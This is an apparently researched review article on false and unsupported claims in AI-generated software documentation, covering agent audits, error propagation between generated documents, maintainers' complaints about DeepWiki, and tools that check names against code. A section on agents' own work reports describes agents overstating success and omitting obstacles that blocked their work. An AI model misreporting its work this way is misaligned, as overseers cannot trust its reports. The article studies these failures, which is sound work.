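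Unfamiliar software does not explain the failures well either. Agents scored about the same on repositories with fewer than 1,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, as on those with at least 5,000, and GPT-5.5 scored 9.7 points higher on the less popular ones. By contrast, Jain and colleagues found that models without documentation did much worse on rarely seen cloud operations. The four agents whose models have a published knowledge cutoff scored 0.3 to 3.7 points out of 100 lower on changes made after it, but differences that small could be due to chance. The scores mix accuracy with other qualities, so a modest effect on accuracy alone might not show up in them. Access to the code seems to remove much of the disadvantage of not having seen it in training.

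Sometimes the agent missed lines that it had been given at the start. A change to Jujutsu, a version-control system, added a byte-string type to its template language. GPT-5.6 Sol received the code change, documented the new type, and corrected the return types of two methods. But it left a third method, `AnnotationLine.content()`, listed as returning a `Template`, although the change included new code for that method. The listing had been true before the change, so the agent's patch left an outdated claim near its own correct text. The agent also failed to mention that converting bytes to an ordinary string now rejects invalid text, which the same change showed.

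Liu and colleagues don't give a cause for this case, but it resembles another common one in their list, at 27.5%. In those patches, the agent found the relevant evidence but began writing without keeping track of which facts the text had to include.

### Writing before the question is settled

Several of these causes involve what Liu and colleagues call *premature closure*, the shift from investigating to drafting before the agent has enough evidence. An agent often starts to write once it has a plausible interpretation or a reasonable page to edit. It may then miss the file that contradicts the interpretation, or other pages that the same change has made false. In 13.3% of patches, the agent updated one page and left another page on the same matter out of date.

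An agent's early guess about whether to edit can persist. For 87 of the benchmark's tasks, the right answer was to leave the documentation alone. Agents still made edits on some of these, from 13 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 64 for GPT-5.5. (Some of the 87 may be mislabelled, because in some cases the only sign that no edit was needed is that nobody made one within 90 days.) The unnecessary edits often began with a misleading cue, such as an internal piece of code whose name sounded like a feature for users. The agent took the name as proof that users would notice the change and looked for somewhere to describe it. It tended not to reconsider, even when it later found evidence that no edit was necessary. This is close to the name bias that Maharaj and colleagues described, except that the agent could check what the name referred to.

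If agents could tell when a question was still open, they would presumably work longer on harder tasks. Liu and colleagues tested this by comparing task difficulty with the effort each agent spent. To avoid judging an agent by its own failures, they measured a task's difficulty for that agent by how many of the other six had produced a patch fit to merge. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that effort rose with every step in difficulty, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. The correlation was 0.034 for the amount of text processed, 0.034 for the number of logged events and 0.030 for the number of tool actions, none reliably different from zero.

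This fits the idea that agents don't recognize when they need more evidence, but it doesn't prove it. Some tasks may be hard because maintainers expect a particular structure or level of detail, which reading more code would not reveal. On those tasks, an agent with good judgment would have no reason to search longer. A stronger test would measure difficulty only by the false claims in the patches, or by how many files an agent has to read to reach the one with the evidence it needs.

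Liu and colleagues found no clear relationship between the cause of a failure and the length of the run, so a long log is not a sign of careful research either. An agent can stop investigating early and then spend most of its effort drafting and polishing an incomplete account.

### Possible explanations

The logs show what agents opened and when they began to write, but not why they stopped looking. Liu and colleagues offer two explanations, both drawn from research on other tasks.

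The first explanation concerns training. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward based on the result. If the reward depends only on the final outcome, an agent that guesses correctly receives the same reward as one that checks, and guessing takes fewer steps. Liu and colleagues cite research on agents that work over many turns, in which rewards for the whole attempt did not reliably teach good reasoning. They also cite an experiment in which rewarding only the outcome made final answers more accurate but the reasoning behind them less accurate. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about exams that give no credit for "I don't know". However, the audit did not test this explanation, because it compared finished agents and did not vary how they were trained.

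The other explanation is that knowing when to stop gathering evidence is itself hard. Agents would need what Liu and colleagues call a reliable stopping rule, a way to tell that they understand the task, the evidence and the affected pages well enough to begin. Liu and colleagues cite SeekBench, a test of agents that search for information, where agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of the attempts examined. Other work they cite found that models may rely on superficial signs, such as how many turns have passed, instead of checking whether they have found the decisive fact. Models also have trouble withdrawing an inference when new evidence contradicts it, and they tend to look for examples that confirm their first idea. That would explain the agents that decided to edit and never reconsidered.

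The two explanations are compatible, because poor rewards could be the reason agents never learn when to stop, but they suggest different remedies. If agents have the skill but lack the incentive, an instruction to list each claim with the line of code that supports it might be enough. If they can't recognize decisive evidence, they would fill the list with lines that only look relevant. Liu and colleagues tried prompts about the reader's goal, scratch notes and explicit verification, but only informally and without a baseline, so they could not say whether any of them helped.

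### When generated documents become evidence

An agent's guess can also spread to documents written by other agents. Suppose the repository already contains a generated docstring that falsely claims `fetch` raises `ConnectionError`. A second agent, documenting `load_page`, which calls `fetch`, reads the docstring instead of the code and writes that `load_page` raises the same error. A third agent uses these two descriptions to write an overview of the directory, and states that its network functions raise exceptions on failure. Each new claim agrees with an existing document, and correcting the docstring for `fetch` would leave the other two claims in place.

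Some documentation systems work in this order by design. MemDocAgent, the system in *Remember Your Trace*, describes functions and classes first, then the directories that contain them, and finally the repository. When it describes a directory, it retrieves the documents it has already written for the contents. This saves much repeated reading of the code, but an error in the description of a widely used function can spread to many later documents. To stop early errors from spreading, the system's verifier compares each draft only with earlier documents that scored above a threshold. But if a draft keeps failing, the system stores the best version to avoid a gap, and the retrieval step, as described, does not appear to keep that version out of later overviews.

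The same paper measured how often documents contradict each other by having a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge pairs of documents about parts of a program that depend on each other. Across existing systems, an average of 13% of pairs were contradictory, and MemDocAgent reduced that rate by about three quarters.

A contradiction between two documents usually means that at least one is wrong, but two documents can also agree because they share an error. If the description of `load_page` copies the error about `ConnectionError`, the two documents are consistent and the copied mistake improves the system's score. A lower contradiction rate could therefore come from fewer errors or from errors that match. MemDocAgent also did best on a separate measure that compares documents with the source code, so matching errors are unlikely to fully explain its lower rate.

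DoGBench provides some evidence that agents trust poor sources. In 5.7% of patches, the agent relied on the wrong source, which included believing stale documentation or generated output over the maintained public contract. That figure also includes cases where the agent relied too heavily on internal code or on what the program happened to permit, so the share due to bad documents is smaller than 5.7%, and unknown.

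Omissions can also spread. Some agents searched the existing documentation for a feature, found nothing, and concluded that the maintainers had left it out on purpose. They then declined to document it, so the next agent to search would find nothing either.

Coding agents also read generated documentation, and it can determine what they build. Arman and Molybog gave the weak agent from their access-control test documentation produced by OpenWiki, LangChain's open-source tool that writes documentation for coding agents. OpenWiki had described the rules as the code applied them, without the intended priority, and the agent did no better than it had with no documentation. The description was true of the code, so no hallucination was spread, but the result shows that a generated document can pass on a program's existing fault as if it were the specification.

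None of these experiments measured how often a false claim reappears in later documents. Researchers could test this fairly easily by planting one false sentence in the docstring of a widely used function, letting an agent document the rest of the repository, and counting the documents that repeat the claim. Running the test with and without the source code in view would show whether agents check a description against the code when they can.

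### Reports on the agent's own work

Agents usually report what they did when they finish a task, and these reports contain unsupported claims too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions in public repositories and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). They caution that this rate applies only to their sample. In a separate set of 339 faulty claims, most of which were identified after a user challenged the agent and it admitted the error, 69% overstated how far the work had succeeded. One agent added four files to a list of six tasks and reported a total of fourteen. The wrong total also went into a status file in the repository, where a later session could have relied on it if the user had not questioned it.

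According to OpenAI, the newer models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol failed more often than GPT-6 Astra, in two tests, to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI also reports that added instructions in its coding tool, Codex, substantially reduced these omissions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays from the system card that the new models performed about as well as the old one on most of the company's other alignment tests. If an agent documenting `fetch` cannot find the definition of `get` and does not mention it, a reviewer cannot tell which sentences about `fetch` are assumptions.

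## How common are unsupported claims, and whom do they mislead?

Published error rates for generated documentation range from about 3% to more than 50%. Better models explain some of that spread, but much of it comes from what the researchers counted. They can report the share of claims that are false or the share of documents with at least one false claim, which is usually much larger. A study that counts documents would record the `fetch` docstring, with its four contradicted claims, as one faulty document.

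### Two labelled studies from 2024

Kang and colleagues had three models write a comment for each of 180 public methods from Java projects in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs. The models were StarCoder, which is open, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (called "GPT-3" in the paper) and GPT-4. One of the researchers checked each of the 540 comments against the developer's own comment, the method's code and the methods it calls, and counted a comment as inaccurate if it contained even one false statement. At least half of StarCoder's comments were inaccurate, as were a third of GPT-3.5's and a fifth of GPT-4's.

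The way Kang and colleagues sampled methods probably raised these rates. They chose files that developers had changed to fix a bug, then took the methods with the longest human comments. A model has more to get wrong when it describes a method that needs a long explanation than when it describes one that returns a stored value. But the researchers counted only statements they could show to be inaccurate, so they would usually have left out an undecidable claim like the one about the nightly sync job.

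The labelling was not always clear-cut, even though the researchers had the code and a human comment. A second researcher independently labelled some of the comments, and the first researcher's labels matched the ones they finally agreed on in 87% of cases. Some comments were hard to judge without knowing the project's subject. For GPT-3.5, the researchers considered the label unambiguous for only 141 of the 180 comments.

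Maharaj and colleagues labelled longer texts. They asked seven models for detailed summaries of 600 Java snippets. An annotator needed half an hour or more to check each summary, often because it meant searching for documentation online, so the researchers kept only about a tenth of the material. The resulting dataset, CodeSumEval, has 411 summaries, of which 130 (31.6%) contain an error.

To reach that figure, the annotators read what each summary said about each code entity it mentioned and decided whether the description was correct. Of the 9,933 entity descriptions, they judged 303 (3.1%) to be wrong and marked another 606 as irrelevant because the collected sentences did not really describe the entity. Two groups checked 4,354 of the descriptions separately, and their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

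These models are several generations old, so neither study gives an error rate for current ones. CodeSumEval is still useful because its two error rates cover the same texts and so show how the rates are related.

### From wrong descriptions to faulty summaries

A summary in CodeSumEval has about 24 entity descriptions on average, and one wrong description is enough to make the whole summary count as faulty. Suppose that each description has the same chance *p* of being wrong, and that errors fall independently of each other. A summary with *n* descriptions is then free of errors with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the share of summaries with at least one error is

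1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With an error rate (*p*) of 3.1% and 24 descriptions per document (*n*), about 53% of documents would contain at least one error. At the same error rate, the share would be 27% for documents with 10 descriptions and 95% for those with 100.

In CodeSumEval, 32% of the summaries contain at least one wrong description. This is well below the 53% expected if errors were spread at random, because the errors cluster. A random spread would produce about 217 faulty summaries with an average of 1.4 wrong descriptions each, but the dataset has 130, with an average of 2.3.

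Errors cluster in some summaries partly because a single misunderstanding can produce several false statements. The model that mistook `getJobID()` for a database lookup also described the connection, the search and what happened to the result. The counting method adds to the clustering, since a false sentence that mentions three entities can count as three wrong descriptions. Summaries also differ in length. Those by Llama 3 70B were about twice as long as those by Granite-20B, and longer summaries would contain more errors even if errors fell at random.

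Because the errors cluster, more summaries are entirely correct than would be expected from the 3.1% alone, which benefits someone who reads only one. For the same reason, a reader who finds one error has good reason to distrust the rest of that summary.

### The 2026 figures beside the older ones

The audit of agents by Liu and colleagues used a third unit, the patch, which can change several pages at once.

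| Study | What the researchers counted | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, 2024 | Comments on one Java method | At least half (StarCoder), a third (GPT-3.5), a fifth (GPT-4) |
| Maharaj and colleagues, 2024 | Summaries of one Java snippet | 31.6% |
| Maharaj and colleagues, 2024 | Descriptions of one code entity | 3.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Patches to user documentation | 36.6% with technical inaccuracies, 6.1% with fabricated content |

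These rows measure different things, so the gap between GPT-4's one fifth and the agents' 36.6% does not show that models became less accurate in two years. GPT-4 wrote a comment on one method that it had been given, while the agents had to find out how a product behaves, sometimes across versions, and then explain it to users. A patch may also contain many more claims than a comment.

Nobody can convert 36.6% into a rate per claim without knowing how many claims the patches contain. If errors fell at random, that figure would imply that about 4.5% of claims were wrong at 10 claims per patch, or 0.9% at 50. These estimates would probably be too low, because errors cluster. On CodeSumEval, where 31.6% of summaries contain an error, the same calculation gives an error rate of 1.6% for descriptions, about half the true rate.

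The error rate per claim better measures how reliable a model's statements are. A developer deciding whether to publish a page without review needs the error rate per document, because one wrong default can break a user's program. Researchers could let readers calculate both rates by publishing the number of claims and errors in each document.

### Do programmers notice?

The harm that errors do depends partly on whether readers catch them, so an error rate does not measure it. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar skill in 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition does not hold. In this study, each assertion described what a function should return, much as a docstring does in words.

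Each programmer saw 10 short functions with their docstrings and an assertion about each one from a language model, and had to decide whether each assertion was correct. One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The wrong assertion for it looks reasonable but fails on some correct results when the first list contains a duplicate.

The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, so it did not indicate when they were likely to be wrong.

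Some of the assertions also came with a comment explaining them in plain language. The comment could be exact, stricter than the assertion, looser, or stricter in some respects and looser in others. Overall, comments did not help. With a poor comment, the odds of an accurate judgement were 42% lower than with a good one. Programmers who read poor comments were also more confident than those who had no comment (4.25 against 3.99).

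The 49% figure does not apply directly to documentation, because an assertion can be harder to read than a sentence. In other ways the task was easier than checking a wiki, because the functions were short, the code was in view, and the programmers knew they were supposed to judge correctness. The result for comments is more relevant, since it suggests that a fluent explanation can make people's judgements less accurate but more confident.

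Kaufman and colleagues also asked 10 developers to think aloud during the task. The developers often checked an assertion by comparing its parts with the function's documentation. This was sensible because the docstrings in the experiment described what the functions were meant to do. A false docstring would lead a developer using this method to accept code that shares the error and reject code that is right. For example, a developer who compared a test for `fetch` with the function's docstring would expect the test to check for a `ConnectionError`.

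Generated documentation can also help, especially people who know less. In *Can Developers Prompt?* (2024), a controlled experiment, participants answered questions about code before and after they generated documentation for it. The documentation helped students understand the more complex code, but its effect on professionals was mixed, and it sometimes confused them. However, students are presumably less able than professionals to tell when an explanation is wrong.

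### What maintainers report about DeepWiki

Most of the evidence of harm outside experiments consists of complaints. Many concern DeepWiki, which Cognition launched in 2025 as a free public version of a tool for its coding agent, Devin. Anyone can open a wiki for a public repository by replacing "github.com" with "deepwiki.com" in its address. Cognition had already indexed more than 50,000 repositories when it announced the launch (*DeepWiki*, 2025), so a project can have a public wiki that its maintainers have never seen.

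Codebook is a spell checker for code that works inside several editors. In *DeepWiki and the loss of control*, its maintainer reports that the project's DeepWiki page recommended an extension for the editor VS Code as the main way to install Codebook, although no such extension was available. The repository contained code for one, but it did not work, the maintainer had never published it, and the main documentation did not mention it.

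Someone the maintainer assumed worked on DeepWiki replied that the extension was in the source code. It was, and other developers found that its folder also contained installation instructions and a changelog entry for an initial release. Those files alone seem to support the claim, but the project's main documentation omitted the extension and the VS Code marketplace did not offer it. The case falls between a fabrication and a distortion, because the extension exists only as code, not as a product.

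A LibreOffice contributor similarly complained about a DeepWiki page that named Buck as the project's build system. The repository does contain Buck files, but developers who investigated concluded that LibreOffice uses them for a side task, publishing some Java packages. In both cases, the error apparently came from assuming that a file was important because it was present. Liu and colleagues saw agents make a related mistake when internal code had a name that sounded like a user feature.

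A reader who looks for a missing extension mostly loses time. An invented package name in an install instruction is more dangerous, because an attacker can register the name on a public package index and upload malicious code under it. Anyone who then follows the instruction installs the attacker's code.

The second account comes from OpenWrt, an operating system for routers. In *Important Consideration*, a post on the project's forum, a maintainer of many of its packages says several users reported "bugs" after reading DeepWiki. DeepWiki's errors included wrong descriptions of configuration options and of what commands do. The packages worked as intended but didn't match the wiki, and some of the users became quite frustrated. The false pages misled the users and also took up the time of a maintainer who had not written them. The maintainer adds that DeepWiki does not regenerate a page when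 the repository changes, so even a page that starts out correct will become outdated.

These are maintainers' own accounts, and neither measures how often DeepWiki is wrong. The Codebook maintainer dislikes how Cognition markets Devin and admits to a bias. The maintainer also claims that every section they examined contained at least one minor factual error, but gives details of only one. In the same article, they praise the site's design and its links to source code.

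The OpenWrt maintainer calls DeepWiki "a very useful and powerful tool" and recommends it as a starting point because volunteers often leave the official documentation thin or out of date. One developer says it played a major part in reworking a large codebase. Another maintainer regularly sends volunteers to it to explore complicated projects, but has caught it describing functions by what their names suggest after the code had changed. This looks like the name bias that Maharaj and colleagues found in summaries.

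Opinions may differ partly because people differ in what they can check. In the forum thread *AI-Generated Documentation(Deepwiki) + Julia*, the developer of a small Julia package found the general description acceptable but the details "really wrong". Another participant asked DeepWiki how to use a feature of a different package and thought the answer looked fine at first glance. Both may be right, since the packages were different. But the people who wrote the code are best placed to find errors in a wiki and have little need of it, while newcomers who are satisfied with it may not have run into an error yet.

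The operator's only direct response in either account is the reply to the Codebook maintainer, if its writer did work there. In Devin's documentation, Cognition promises "detailed and accurate answers grounded in your code" from DeepWiki and its code search together. Maintainers can influence the wiki by adding a file named `.devin/wiki.json` to the repository, with notes for the generator and a list of pages to create. A note could state that Codebook's extension is unreleased, but the maintainer would also have to list every page the wiki should have, because the tool creates only those pages. Cognition presents the file mainly as a way to cover neglected parts of large repositories, and nobody seems to have tested how well it prevents false claims.

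The file also helps only those who know that the wiki exists, and the same documentation page gives no procedure for removing a public wiki. One maintainer reports getting an immediate opt-out after sending a stern message, while another says that a similar request went unanswered. The Codebook maintainer wants Cognition to ask first and to let developers see the text before publishing it, arguing that a chatbot's mistake reaches one person while a published page also reaches search engines.

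### Models as readers

Models also use generated wikis. Ask Devin, Cognition's tool for questions about code, uses the wiki to find relevant context, and a coding agent may read a docstring before it changes a function. It therefore matters whether a model performs better with wrong documentation or with none.

In an early experiment, researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write unit tests for the 164 short Python functions in HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark. A unit test runs a function on a chosen input and checks the result against an expected value, so to write a test that passes, a model has to predict what the function does. The researchers prepared several versions of each function, all with the full code, and measured the share of tests that passed.

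| Version of the function | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No comments or docstring | 44.7% | 78.5% |
| A comment or docstring from a different function | 22.1% | 68.1% |
| No comments, and names replaced with those of animals | 40.6% | 76.6% |

Pass rates did not differ significantly between functions with their own docstrings and the same functions with no comments. The wrong docstring halved GPT-3.5's pass rate and lowered GPT-4's by about 10 percentage points. GPT-4 also wrote fewer tests with the wrong docstring, 2,324 instead of 3,832, and both models' tests ran fewer lines of the code than in any other version. The false description therefore misled the models even though they had the code that contradicted it, whereas missing documentation made little difference.

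GPT-3.5's low rates partly reflect badly formed tests, so the drop for GPT-4 is more informative. Both models are now old, and either may have been trained on the HumanEval functions. The experiment was also a crude imitation of hallucination, because a docstring from another function is entirely wrong, whereas a generated one is usually right about most things. One false line might do less damage because it affects fewer tests. It could also be harder to recognize, since a docstring for the wrong function gives a model many signs of a mismatch.

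More recent work also shows that documentation adds little when a model can do the task without it. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), seven models wrote whole classes. Docstrings did not significantly improve the results for five of them, and the gains for the other two were negligible. The quality of the documentation can matter more than its presence. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) presents a tool that generates documentation meant to describe a function accurately and completely. With that documentation, a model predicted the function's output with 12.8% to 24.5% higher accuracy than with human-written documentation or text from a simpler generator. This comparison does not separate the effect of removing false claims from that of filling gaps.

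A gap does more harm when the code does not contain the missing information. For example, the weak agent in Arman and Molybog's test could not work out the priority rule without the description. By contrast, any model that has the source of `fetch` can see what the function returns after the loop.

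## Can software check the names in a document against the code?

A reader can see from the signature of `fetch` that it has no `timeout` parameter, but has to follow its loop to find out that it makes three attempts and not four. A program can check names like `timeout` across a whole repository, because this mostly involves searching for them.

Developers had programs that checked names in documentation against code before language models wrote much documentation. *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (2023) describes DOCER, which uses search patterns to pick names such as `HttpClient` out of README files and wiki pages. It counts how often each name occurs in the current source code and in the version from when the page was last updated. If the name occurs only in the older version, DOCER reports an outdated reference. It found at least one outdated reference in 28.9% of the 1,000 most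 popular projects on GitHub.

DOCER reports only names that have disappeared from the code, so it misses names that a model invented, which appear in neither version. A text search can also miss something real. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022) notes that the tool may wrongly report a reference to a file as outdated, because the code often does not spell out the file's path.

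To catch invented names, software has to check whether each name in the document exists in the current code. The documentation system DocAgent and the Entity Tracing Framework (ETF) both do this, but ETF also uses a model to evaluate the text's claims about each name.

### DocAgent's map of the repository

DocAgent parses the repository so that it can document each component after the ones it depends on. It uses each file's syntax tree, a structured representation of the code, to list the functions, methods and classes and to record which depend on which, for example because one calls or inherits from another. If several components depend on each other in a circle, it treats them as one.

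In the `fetch` example, DocAgent would document `get` first, then `fetch`, then any function that calls `fetch`. When its agents reach `fetch`, they can read a description of `get` and don't need to open everything that `get` calls. This keeps the amount of text manageable in a large repository.

Yang and colleagues use the same map to check the finished docstrings. GPT-4o reads each docstring and lists the classes, functions, methods and attributes of the repository that it mentions. The prompt tells GPT-4o to leave out Python keywords, built-in types and common outside libraries. A program then looks up each name in the map, and the *existence ratio* is

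existence ratio = distinct names found in the repository ÷ distinct names mentioned.

The test covered 366 components from nine Python repositories, all created after January 1, 2025. The July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini and several CodeLlama models wrote the docstrings. These models are older than the repositories, so they could not have been trained on them.

| System | Names mentioned | Existence ratio | Names found, by calculation | "Verified" in the paper |
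|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocAgent with GPT-4o mini | 305 | 95.74% | 292 | 265 |
| DocAgent with CodeLlama-34B | 600 | 88.17% | 529 | 354 |
| GPT-4o mini, given only the snippet | 347 | 61.10% | 212 | 366 |
| CodeLlama-34B, given only the snippet | 488 | 68.03% | 332 | 366 |
| CodeLlama-13B, as code completion | 131 | 45.04% | 59 | 338 |

Given only the snippet, GPT-4o mini mentioned 135 names that were not in the repository, compared with 13 when it ran inside DocAgent. This fits the explanation that models guess about code they have not seen, in this case the internal parts of unfamiliar projects.

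### A column that does not add up

The last two columns of the table differ in every row, though they should match because the paper defines the existence ratio as verified names divided by extracted names. For GPT-4o mini with only the snippet, the paper even lists more verified names (366) than extracted ones (347).

The ratios themselves are probably right. Multiplying each one by the number of extracted names gives a whole number, apart from rounding, in all five rows and in the four rows of a second experiment. A percentage chosen at random would rarely give a whole number in even one row.

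It is unclear what the "Verified" column counts. It might be the number of docstrings checked, since 366 is also the number of components in the test, but the second experiment covered only 50 components and its "Verified" figures run from 164 to 190. The README that Yang and colleagues published with their code does not explain the column either, and describes the docstring evaluator as "primarily focusing on completeness".

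The second experiment tested whether the order in which components are documented matters. DocAgent documented 50 randomly chosen components, once in its usual order and once in random order. In random order, the agents could still open the code that a component depended on, but they were less likely to find a finished docstring for it. The existence ratio fell from 94.6% to 86.8% with GPT-4o mini and from 87.8% to 83.1% with CodeLlama-34B.

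For GPT-4o mini, these ratios imply that 212 of 224 names were found with the usual order and 144 of 166 with random order. Dividing the printed "Verified" figures by the extracted ones gives 83% and 99% instead, which would suggest that random order works better.

The difference for GPT-4o mini is between 12 missing names and 22, so a few bad docstrings could account for much of it. The paper reports no significance test for this comparison. The name counts are also puzzling, since the docstrings for 50 components yielded 224 names and those for all 366 yielded only 305. Repeated names could explain this, because the ratio counts each name once, but the paper doesn't report whether the docstrings repeat them.

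If the effect is real, a likely reason is that the earlier docstrings contain correct names that the writer can reuse. The writer could reuse a false statement just as easily. If the docstring for `load_page` copied the false claim about `ConnectionError` from `fetch`, the existence ratio might not fall, because every repository name in the docstring could still exist.

### How much of the gain is about truth?

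DocAgent uses a different prompt from the snippet-only baseline, and it also has a search tool, a reviewing step and access to other docstrings. The gap between 61.1% and 95.7% therefore can't show which of these differences helped.

*Remember Your Trace* later compared DocAgent with plain prompting on 20 other Python repositories and measured the share of checkable claims that the source code supports. With GPT-5-mini as the writer, DocAgent scored 89.8% and plain prompting 88.3%. With Qwen3-Coder, a smaller open model, DocAgent scored 90.0% and plain prompting 80.9%.

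These gaps are much smaller than the 35 percentage points in Meta's test. One likely reason is that the prompted model in this comparison also saw the code that each component directly depends on. If so, much of DocAgent's advantage on names may come from showing the model the right code, which a simple script can do. But the comparison is rough because the models writing the documentation were newer and the figures for plain prompting include overviews of directories and whole repositories, which DocAgent does not write.

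### Judging the sentences around each name

A sentence can be false even when the name in it exists in the code. ETF, which Maharaj and colleagues built for summaries of Java code, uses four steps to try to catch both nonexistent names and false statements about real ones.

1. A parser lists the classes, methods, variables and other named parts of the code.
2. GPT-4o extracts the code entities from the summary, and a filter removes any that do not occur in the summary's text.
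3. A program matches the two lists by comparing strings. A sentence that mentions an unmatched entity counts as a source of extrinsic hallucination.
4. For each matched entity, the program collects every sentence that contains it. A model then reads these sentences with the code, and labels the description correct, incorrect or irrelevant.

The second step needs a language model because words such as "list" and "while" can be either code or ordinary English. GPT-4o did this fairly well. Its lists overlapped with those of human annotators by 0.81, where 1 means identical. Smaller models were much less reliable, and 36% of the entities CodeLlama-7B returned were not in the summary. The researchers also tried using a model to collect the sentences in the fourth step, but it made up sentences, so they went back to string matching.

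ETF labels a whole summary as hallucinated if any description in it is wrong. For example, it detects the "Hub" API that a model invented from the class name `HubException`, because nothing in the code is named just "Hub".

ETF is slower than asking a model for one verdict, because a summary in CodeSumEval needs about 24 judgements on average. The researchers concede that so many model calls make it hard to use in a tool that must respond immediately.

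### What an F1 of 0.73 means

A checker can fail by missing faulty summaries or by flagging sound ones. Its *precision* is the share of flagged summaries that really are faulty, and its *recall* is the share of faulty summaries that it flags. (This is the precision of the checker, which is separate from the claim precision of a document.) The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

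The F1 score is 1 for a perfect checker and low if either precision or recall is low. Maharaj and colleagues report a macro average, which is the mean of the F1 score for finding faulty summaries and the F1 score for finding sound ones.

| Judge | F1 when it judged the whole summary directly | F1 with ETF |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.45 | 0.61 |
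| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.24 | 0.41 |

ETF improved the score of every model, but the direct scores are strangely low. CodeSumEval has 130 faulty summaries and 281 sound ones. A program that labeled every summary sound would score 0.41, while one that labeled every summary faulty would score 0.24, the same as Mistral 7B. GPT-4o scored close to that, at 0.28, so it probably labeled nearly every summary faulty too.

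The prompt may well have caused this. The direct-judgement prompt required the model to list, in a strict format, the entities that the summary described incorrectly, with no option to answer that there were none. In ETF, the judge could choose the label "correct". Part of the rise from 0.28 to 0.73 may therefore come from a better question rather than from tracing entities. A direct prompt that allowed the answer "no errors" would have been a fairer baseline.

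GPT-4o's published averages also imply that ETF flagged about 70% of the faulty summaries, and that about 40% of the summaries it flagged were sound. That might be accurate enough to decide which summaries a person should read first, but it is too inaccurate to reject summaries automatically.

GPT-4o's F1 for single entities was 0.61, compared with 0.49 for calling every description correct. Errors are much harder to find here because only about 3% of the descriptions are wrong. If the test used all the descriptions that annotators had labelled correct or incorrect, the published averages imply that GPT-4o caught a little under half of the wrong ones and that only about one in five of its flags was right.

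The score for whole summaries can be higher because a faulty summary counts as caught even if the judge flagged a true sentence and passed the false one. Maharaj and colleagues present ETF as a way to locate errors within a summary, but judging by the entity scores, most of its flags would probably lead a developer to sentences that are correct.

All of these judges are now old, and current models would probably do better at the fourth step. But they would not help with sentences that never reach that step.

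### The `fetch` docstring under both checks

ETF parses Java, but its steps would work the same way for Python. The table shows what each method would probably do with the seven claims.

| Claim | Verdict | Existence ratio | ETF |
|---|---|---|---|
| `url` is the address requested | Supported | Probably not counted | The name matches, so the model judges the sentence |
| It returns the body of the first successful response | Supported | Not counted | Judged only if the extraction step treats "response" as a variable |
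| After a failure it retries three more times | Contradicted | Probably not counted | The name `retries` matches, and the model has to count the attempts |
| It takes a `timeout` | Contradicted | Probably not counted | Flagged, because the name matches nothing |
| It waits longer after each failure | Contradicted | Not counted | Never judged, because the sentence contains no name |
| It raises `ConnectionError` if every response is unsuccessful | Contradicted | Not counted | Flagged, because the name is not in the function |
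| It was written for a nightly sync job | Undecidable | Not counted | Never judged, because the sentence contains no name |

The existence ratio may have no value for this docstring. DocAgent's extraction prompt asks for classes, functions, methods and attributes, and `timeout` is a parameter, so there may be no names to count. If GPT-4o listed the parameters anyway, even a search for the real parameter `retries` might fail, because the map, as the paper describes it, contains functions, methods and classes. If the docstring also mentioned that `fetch` calls `get`, its existence ratio would be 100%, but the code would still contradict four of its claims.

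`ConnectionError` is a built-in Python exception, so GPT-4o's prompt includes an instruction to skip it. Looking up the name would not expose the false claim anyway, because the class exists. The false claim is about when `fetch` raises it, and no list of names contains that information.

ETF would flag the `ConnectionError` sentence because it compares the docstring with the function alone, and the exception doesn't appear in the function. But if `get` raises a `ConnectionError` when the network is down, ETF would flag a correct warning about it for the same reason.

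A simpler tool, the linter docvet, checks Python docstrings against fixed rules, including whether the documented parameters match the code. Such a rule needs no language model and can reliably catch an invented parameter like `timeout`. Another rule could compare the "Raises" section with the `raise` statements in the function, and would flag the `ConnectionError`. But like ETF, it would also flag a true warning about an exception from `get`. Docvet's developers state that structural checks do not establish that the text is correct.

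### How many errors involve a wrong name?

Of the errors Bae and colleagues found in their 300 model-written summaries, 14% were wrong names and 15% were wrong types. Another 35% were misdescribed functionality, and 33% were irrelevant or unverifiable content.

A perfect name check would therefore catch about one in seven errors. It might catch fewer, because the 14% includes cases where the summary confuses two parts of a project that have the same name, and a simple lookup would accept those. It might also catch a few more, because some of the unverifiable content may mention things that don't exist.

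The share is probably smaller for agents that can search a repository while they write, since they can already run the same search as a name check. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, technical inaccuracies were about six times as common as fabricated content.

### Other ways to miss an error

Models often paraphrase names. CodeLlama-7B described a Java method that returns a `PreparedStatement`, an object that holds a database query, but wrote "prepared statement" as two ordinary words. Maharaj and colleagues give this as an example of a name that the extraction step can miss, so that nobody judges the sentences about it. The paraphrase could have hidden a real error, because one of those sentences claims that the method creates *and executes* the statement, while the code shown only creates it, fills in its parameters and returns it.

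Matching can also flag true statements. When Mistral 7B summarized a short method that only calls another version of itself, it added a longer piece of code to show "a more detailed look at the implementation". ETF marked the names in that code as ungrounded, although such details may be accurate. Across the seven models that wrote the summaries, 9% to 20% of entities matched nothing in the code. Annotators judged only about 3% of entity descriptions wrong, so many of the unmatched names were probably harmless.

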